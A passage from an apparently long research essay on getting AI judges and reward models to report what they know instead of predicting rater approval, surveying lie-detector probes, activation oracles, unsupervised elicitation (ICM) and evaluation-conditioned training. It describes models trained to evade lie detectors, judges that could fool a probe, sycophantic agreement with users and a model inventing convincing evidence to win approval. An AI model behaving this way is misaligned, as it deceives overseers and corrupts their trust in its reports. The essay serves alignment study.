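The results from the quirky models are a stronger reply. CCS probes trained on Alice's questions rarely switched to Bob's answers in his contexts, so their bias sometimes favors the truth over a simulated opinion. The theorems also don't apply to probes trained with labels, because examples on which truth and opinion differ can rule out a probe that follows opinion. A probe can also be useful without being more accurate than a rater. Mallen and colleagues note that it can help if its mistakes differ from those of people and of the model's output, because a disagreement then gives developers a reason to investigate.

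### Tests on newer models

Probes trained on labeled data have done worse in later experiments. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three language models play characters whose beliefs contradict reality, such as conspiracy theorists. They tested eight probes from earlier work on 8,916 human-reviewed responses. Many failed to flag the falsehoods, particularly when they had to distinguish correct from incorrect answers given by the same character. Detecting these falsehoods is similar to detecting when a judge answers as its rater would. The results show that a probe trained on labeled data can still fail if truth is correlated with other features in that data.

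In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested four lie detectors on 31 openly available models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters. When prompts told the models to lie, all four detectors worked better on more capable models. Cooney also trained 13 models to hold hidden beliefs and checked for those beliefs in the models' written reasoning. The two probes and a detector based on word probabilities did much worse on these models.

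Only a detector that read the written reasoning still performed well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82 (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers). Part of its advantage came from Cooney's method of verifying beliefs, which favored those that appeared in the reasoning. A reward model that outputs only a number has no written reasoning, so developers would have to rely on the kinds of detector that did worse.

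In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models, which they call oracles, to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. In one demonstration, the other model had learned to play *Taboo*, giving hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle's answers identified both the word and the model's goal. The oracles could also answer questions quite unlike those in their training, and training on more varied tasks consistently improved them.

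In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) had already recovered the secret word from a *Taboo* model, both by examining its internal state and by studying its outputs alone. Since the outputs alone were enough, the game doesn't establish that internal access is necessary. *Split Personality Training* (2026) instead trains a second persona within the model, so it can use the model's internal state directly.

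An oracle plays the same role as the reporter in the SmartVault and can fail in similar ways. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle may reconstruct the original text from the activations and answer from that text alone. For the download function, the oracle could recover the code, find the flaw itself and answer "insecure" even if the judge had missed it. A correct answer therefore wouldn't establish that the judge knew about the flaw.

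Training can also defeat an internal test. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) describes a model trained to evade the paper's own method of reading knowledge that a model won't reveal, and recommends combining the method with other checks. A developer who trained a judge to satisfy a probe could produce a similar result by accident, because the judge might learn to change the activations the probe reads without changing how it computes its score.

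### What a test on a preference model would need

These experiments examined question-answering models, chatbots playing characters and models trained to predict measurements. None probed a judge trained on human preferences. Macijauskas came closest by turning a probe into a reward model, but the underlying model had learned to answer questions, not to predict raters' choices. *Opening LLM Judges* describes a gap between a judge's internal states and its output, but finding that gap would not by itself show that the judge was predicting a rater.

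A direct test would start with comparisons that raters got wrong and for which researchers know the correct answer. The researchers would train one probe for correctness and another for approval, using examples on which the two differ, and apply both to the preference model as it scores new comparisons. If the correctness probe worked on cases the model understood but failed on the new ones, the model might have missed the flaw. If both probes worked and the score followed approval, the researchers could alter each signal in turn. Reversing the approval signal should change a human simulator's score, while reversing the correctness signal should have little effect, except where the simulator uses correctness to predict what the rater will notice.

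## Experiments and proposals that change the labels or the training signal

Developers can also change a judge's training so that reporting what it knows fits the labels better than predicting a rater's approval does. The most direct way is to get labels from people who know more than an ordinary rater.

### Labels from better-informed people

Christiano and colleagues consider three sources of such labels. In the first, one person operates the SmartVault, tries to fool the people watching, and then labels what happened. For a code judge, an engineer would hide a flaw in a function and then label the function "insecure". A judge that predicts an ordinary reviewer's verdict would get this label wrong, while a direct translator that had detected the flaw would get it right.

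A simulator with enough computation can adapt by checking for every trick that an operator might think of. It then makes mistakes in training only when the AI misses the operator's trick, and the direct translator is wrong in those cases too. No training example favors the direct translator anymore, and the two give different answers only later, when the AI finds an attack that no person could have planned.

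The second source is people who learn from AI assistants. Under proposals such as debate and amplification, developers would train the assistants on tasks that break down into parts small enough for a person to check. Christiano and colleagues assume that this training works and that the assistants honestly explain what they find. Operators could then plan tampering that no unaided person would understand, and label it.

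People would still have to acquire the new knowledge through arguments, experiments and other steps they can follow, while gradient descent isn't limited to such steps. Christiano and colleagues compare a future version of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, with a system that can explain why a protein folds as it does. The second system might cost far more to train. Christiano and colleagues want a method that adds only a little to the cost of training the original AI, and the assistants might not be able to teach people everything that AI had learned within that budget. A simulator of the assisted people would then fit all their labels but fail to report what the AI knew and they didn't.

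The third source, imitative generalization, avoids the need for explanation. A search procedure looks for the change to a person's picture of the world that would most improve their predictions. The person adopts it and then labels the data. However, the picture that predicts best might not include diamonds or robbers. A person who adopted it could predict the video very accurately without being able to say whether the diamond was still there.

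People could study the new picture directly and look for a way to connect it to familiar objects. Christiano and colleagues think the right connection might be obvious once someone found it, but finding it is the original problem of translating a model's knowledge into human terms. So they turned to penalties on the simulator.

Their counterexamples assume ideal assistants, but real ones have already helped raters. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI found that model-written critiques helped people notice flaws in summaries that they would otherwise have missed. However, an assistant can only point out flaws it can put into words, and those models were better at detecting flaws than at describing them. An assistant trained for approval could even make raters' judgments worse, as the question-answering model did when it learned to invent convincing evidence.

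### Approval from an ideal rater

A developer might define the judge's target as idealized approval, the verdict a rater would give with more time, better tools and honest help. For the tidy download function, a reviewer might need only a list of the server's folders to spot the flaw. A judge that simulated this better-informed reviewer would correctly call the function insecure. But the judge would still approve a function whose flaw the reviewer missed even with that help.

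Better raters therefore shift the point at which predicting their approval and reporting the truth lead a judge to different answers. They remove that difference only if they catch every flaw the judge can detect.

The earlier loss calculation gives an idea of how much is gained. With predictable mistakes on 4% of comparisons, the simulator overcame a 9,000-bit disadvantage after about 37,000 comparisons. Suppose assistance reduces the mistakes to 0.5%, all still predictable. The simulator's gain is then

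$$-0.995\log_2 0.995 - 0.005\log_2 0.005 = 0.045 \text{ bits},$$

and it catches up after about 198,000 comparisons. Cutting the mistakes to an eighth makes the honest judge's advantage last only about five times as long. The calculation leaves out one benefit, which is that a well-informed rater may also take more bits to simulate.

### Labels that a model generates itself

Developers can also train a model without raters' labels. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had a pretrained model label examples and then trained it on those labels. Their algorithm, internal coherence maximization (ICM), searches for a set of labels that don't contradict each other and in which the model can predict each label from the others.

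Let $D$ be a set of examples $x_i$ with labels $y_i$. The algorithm hides one label at a time, shows the model all the others, and records the probability that the model gives to the hidden one. The sum of the logarithms measures mutual predictability:

$$\mathcal{P}_\theta(D) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log P_\theta\big(y_i \mid x_i,\, D \setminus (x_i, y_i)\big).$$

Giving every example the same label could also make the labels easy to predict. To prevent this, the algorithm counts the contradictions $\mathcal{I}(D)$ between pairs of labels. It can't accept both "A is better than B" and "B is better than A", for instance, or two different answers to the same math problem. The full score is

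$$U(D) = \alpha\,\mathcal{P}_\theta(D) - \mathcal{I}(D),$$

where $\alpha$ sets how much predictability counts.

One of the paper's examples has two pairs of opposite claims. The first pair is about whether lying or honesty is more harmless, and the second compares cheating on software tests with writing correct code in the same way. Consistency requires one true claim in each pair, which leaves four possible sets of labels. Mutual predictability favors the set in which honesty and correct code are both more harmless, because a model given one of these labels predicts the other.

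Trying every possible set of labels would take far too long, so ICM builds the set gradually:

1. It gives random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
2. It picks another example, or one it has already labeled, and gives it the label that the model finds most likely in light of the others.
3. It resolves any contradictions by choosing the consistent combination with the highest score.
4. It keeps the change if the score rises. If the score falls by an amount $d$, it keeps the change with probability $e^{-d/T}$, where $T$ shrinks as the search goes on.

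With the paper's settings, $T$ falls from 10 to about 1.3 over the first thousand steps, so the chance of keeping a change that lowers the score by 5 points falls from 61% to 2%. The algorithm can revisit old labels, so it can correct early mistakes. Even when Wen and colleagues made all the initial labels wrong, accuracy on TruthfulQA, the test of common false beliefs, dropped only moderately.

The table compares the accuracy of Llama models that learned from existing labels with those that learned from ICM's.

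| Task | Standard for a correct answer | Existing labels | ICM labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to school math problems | Answer key and reasoning steps | 78.1% | 77.0% |
| TruthfulQA | The dataset's answers | 92.0% | 90.9% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless response (Alpaca) | Majority vote of four people | 65.5% | 68.0% |
| Telling which of two blog posts a man wrote | The authors' own statements | 80.5% | 79.7% |

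On the first three tasks, probes trained with contrast-consistent search (CCS) reached only 67%, 63% and 53%.

The existing training labels for Alpaca came from one person per comparison, while the test labels were the majority vote of four people. ICM's advantage on that test means it predicted the majority's approval better than a model trained on single raters' labels. If the four people usually miss the same flaws, a judge can score higher on this test by missing them too.

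Wen and colleagues chose the blog task, guessing an author's gender, because models are much better at it than people. Five annotators were right on about 60% of test pairs, and their labels for the 48 training examples were 53.8% accurate. A model prompted with those labels performed below its full ability, while one prompted with ICM's labels did about as well as one prompted with the true labels. On this task, ICM found the correct answers rather than the human ones. But the model probably learned little about how people guess an author's gender, whereas it may have learned a great deal about how reviewers react to code.

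The researchers also used the method to train a reward model, based on Claude 4 Sonnet, to act as a judge for a commercial assistant. They used 5,000 comparisons and no human labels. The model averaged 0.79 on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. The same model did better on average when trained on Anthropic's human labels for those comparisons, with the clearest advantage on two difficult parts of the test.

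They then used the two kinds of reward model to train assistants. The assistants scored about the same on average, though the unsupervised one did better on chat and safety and worse on math and code. The scores came from another reward model, based on Claude 4 Opus, so they may reflect approval more than correctness. *Unsupervised Elicitation*, a summary of the work by Wen, Ankner and colleagues, describes an earlier experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku in which the unsupervised assistant beat the human-supervised one. The current paper claims only that the two assistants match.

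### Does coherence select the truth?

Farquhar and colleagues had shown that CCS can find any consistent feature, including a simulated person's opinion. Wen and colleagues introduced mutual predictability to address this. It rules out arbitrary sets of labels, but a rater's beliefs can be mutually predictable too. If a model sees the label "secure" on several short functions that pass their tests, it can confidently predict the same label for the tidy download function. "A reviewer would call this secure" is a coherent concept, and a model trained on code reviews may have learned it at least as well as security itself.

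A theoretical paper, *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026), claims to prove that optimizing for coherence is equivalent to preferring labels with a short description. If so, ICM relies on the same kind of simplicity that Christiano used to compare the direct translator with the human simulator. It would favor either the truth or the raters' beliefs, whichever is simpler for the pretrained model to describe.

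Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, found that the consistency rule for TruthfulQA had used the correct answers. It required answers to the same question to get the same label whenever their true labels matched. For example, one question asks for the largest city in Europe that doesn't host its national government, and the dataset includes London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg as answers that share a label. A model that knows London is a capital could therefore label all four correctly. This leak may explain part of the 90.9% accuracy, so the result is weaker evidence than it seems that a model's labels can follow the truth even when a false belief is common.

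Shrivastava and colleagues also found that much simpler methods explain most of ICM's success. Showing a model a few examples with random labels recovered 53% to 93% of the gap between its accuracy without examples and its accuracy with many correctly labeled ones. The examples apparently clarified the task. Feeding the model's own predictions back as examples, while removing contradictions, recovered 83% to 100% of the gap. When the researchers increased the training set from about 2,000 examples to 30,000, accuracy rose by about 10 percentage points with correct labels, but the unsupervised methods mostly gained nothing or collapsed. They did not test ICM itself at that size.

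They had trouble reproducing ICM with its official code and confirmed settings. On Alpaca, its label accuracy rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before it had labeled 256 examples. A developer without correct labels wouldn't have known when to stop.

Wen and colleagues showed that ICM can't find a concept that isn't prominent in the model. They built a dataset in which the better of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun, and ICM did no better than guessing. This is reassuring if a rater's mistakes are as arbitrary as a preference for poems that mention the sun, but less so if they are familiar human mistakes.

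Some of the same critics then built tests in which truth competes with a more prominent feature. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) gave models two solutions to a math problem and stated that a character agreed with one, chosen at random. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Adding punctuation to one solution usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing its tense by less than 2.

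They also used political statements labeled for both factual accuracy and political leaning. When the prompt asked about accuracy, almost every method's answers still matched the political labels better. The only exceptions were combinations of many probes of one type.

Having few or no malicious examples in the training data caused another problem. When 99% or 100% of the sequences of computer commands were safe, no method trained on them distinguished safe from malicious sequences with an AUROC above 0.75. A probe trained only on simple, correctly labeled number comparisons reached 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model, but 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter one. Code judges would face similar data, since most code developers submit isn't malicious.

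Canavan and colleagues tested repeated prompting as a lower-compute substitute for ICM and did not fine-tune the models, so their results don't establish how ICM itself would handle a prominent false belief. But they warn that such failures could go unnoticed, because these methods are most useful where nobody has correct labels to check the results against.

ICM also still requires people to specify what they want. Wen and colleagues suggest that people could write the principles and have the algorithm label which response follows them better. Someone would still need to check that the model interprets a word such as "secure" as intended. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, by Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, applies ICM to moral judgments, where correct labels for such a check are hard even to construct.

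### Telling a model how good its feedback is

In evaluation-conditioned training, Harris and colleagues keep flawed human feedback but add a description of the evaluator, including the evaluator's limitations, to each training prompt. The model learns how the rewarded answer changes with the evaluator. When they use the model, developers describe an ideal evaluator that never appeared in training. For example, a code judge might train on verdicts marked "two-minute review" and "one-hour review with testing", and then be asked for the verdict of a reviewer who misses nothing.

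Their second experiment is close to an AI judge's work. A user gives an answer to a one-digit addition problem, and a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters says whether it is correct. The prompt states how suggestible the evaluator is. That suggestibility, $s$, determines the reward for agreeing with the user:

| User's answer | Reward for "correct" | Reward for "incorrect" |
|---|---|---|
| Right | The larger of 1 and $s$ | 0 |
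| Wrong | $s$ | 1 |

In training, $s$ ranged from 0.5 to 1.5. Harris and colleagues then tested the model with a prompt describing an evaluator who was not suggestible at all ($s = 0$).

| Training | Wrong answers approved | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 52.6% |
| No description of the evaluator | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Descriptions shuffled at random | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| Correct descriptions | 21.6% | 73.8% |

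The approval figures appear to be shares of all questions, about half of which contained a wrong answer. If so, the untrained model approved almost every wrong answer. The averages in the last row combine six runs in which the model learned to follow the description and three in which it kept agreeing with the user.

The value $s = 0$ lies outside the training range, but training had already rewarded the behavior it calls for. Rejecting a wrong answer earns more reward than approving it whenever $s$ is below 1, which was true for half of the training range. For a strict evaluator, the model only had to keep doing what had earned the most reward with a moderately strict one. A code judge would face a harder version of this test if every reviewer in its training data, however careful, had missed the same kind of flaw, because no reward would have shown it that a better reviewer would object.

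Harris and colleagues also used the held-out range to choose which version of each model to keep. They tested the model at $s = 0.25$ every 50 training steps. They could do this because anyone can check a one-digit sum. For code that no reviewer understands, developers would have no correct verdicts to base this choice on.

In the other experiment, the researchers trained a Llama model on political articles written from four progressive or conservative perspectives, with the perspective stated in the prompt, and then asked it to be unbiased. An AI grader rated 64.8% of its pairs of responses as even-handed, compared with 49.8% for a model trained without the stated perspectives. However, the same model had scored 82.0% before this training when asked to be unbiased. Stating the perspectives may therefore have preserved some of an existing ability instead of teaching the model to infer what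 an ideal evaluator would want. The grader and the model that wrote the training articles were both versions of Claude, so Harris and colleagues treat the scores as only a rough indication.

They discuss two objections. The first is that a description of the feedback may itself be wrong, though they argue that describing how feedback falls short is easier than giving perfect feedback. The second is that a model may treat each description as a clue to which real evaluator produced the reward, and ignore any description that matches no real evaluator. They expect models to take even hypothetical descriptions partly at face value, but say they are uncertain.

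A human simulator asked for the verdict of a perfect reviewer could also answer with what people *believe* such a reviewer would say. It would then still call the tidy function secure, consistent with everything it had learned about reviewers. The method works as intended only if the phrase "misses nothing" leads the judge to use its own knowledge of the code.

### Supervising a judge's reasons

A rater's choice between two responses carries very little information, and a judge can often match it by relying on length or tone. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) train judges to match the reasons people give as well as their choices. They use "deceptive alignment" to describe a judge reaching the right verdict for the wrong reasons. The term usually implies that a model behaves well in training to serve a goal of its own, which these judges need not have.

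One study used GPT-5 to split the written explanations in a dataset of expert preferences into separate, specific reasons. A judge lists its own reasons before giving a verdict, and another model matches them one to one with the human reasons. Rationale consistency is the average share of human reasons that the judge's list covers. In one comparison of short advertisements, OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose the same response as the expert. o3 gave three of the expert's four reasons, including that the other response broke a 100-character limit. o3-mini gave none of them and instead praised the emoji in the winning response. The best of 19 models covered only about 40% of the human reasons overall.

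In training, the reward is the product of two scores:

$$R = R_{\text{rationale}} \times R_{\text{outcome}}.$$

$R_{\text{outcome}}$ is 1 if the verdict matches the human label and 0 otherwise. $R_{\text{rationale}}$ is higher when the judge finds more of the human reasons and lists them first. Each matching reason in the judge's list adds the share of reasons up to and including it that match, and the total is divided by the number of human reasons. If a person gave four reasons and only the judge's first and third reasons match, the score is $(1 + 2/3)/4 \approx 0.42$.

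Training on verdicts alone made the judges' reasons worse. Rationale consistency fell from 25% to 21%, and the share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%. With the combined reward, consistency rose to 37% and one-sided praise almost disappeared. The verdicts improved too. The larger of two Qwen judges scored 82.0% on JudgeBench, a test of difficult knowledge, reasoning, math and code questions, compared with 75.7% after training on verdicts alone. The judges apparently learned from the human reasons to check things they had not learned to check from verdicts alone.

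This is good evidence against the use of surface cues, but the judge is still trained to predict human approval. In the advertising example, one of the expert's four reasons was that hashtags are inappropriate in advertisements. That is a matter of taste, and a judge is rewarded for predicting it just as it is for counting characters.

Raters who miss a flaw also leave it out of their reasons. Suppose raters prefer the tidy download function because it is short, passes its tests and is easy to read. A human simulator can get the full reward of 1 by predicting these three reasons along with the verdict, while a direct translator that rejects the function gets 0, however accurate its reasons are.

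A judge that chose the tidy function but listed the security flaw first, followed by the reviewers' three reasons, would earn $(1/2 + 2/3 + 3/4)/3 = 0.64$. Training would therefore discourage it from putting the most important fact first. Listing the flaw last would not change the reward, because unmatched reasons at the end of the list don't affect the score, so training would not encourage the judge to mention the flaw at all.
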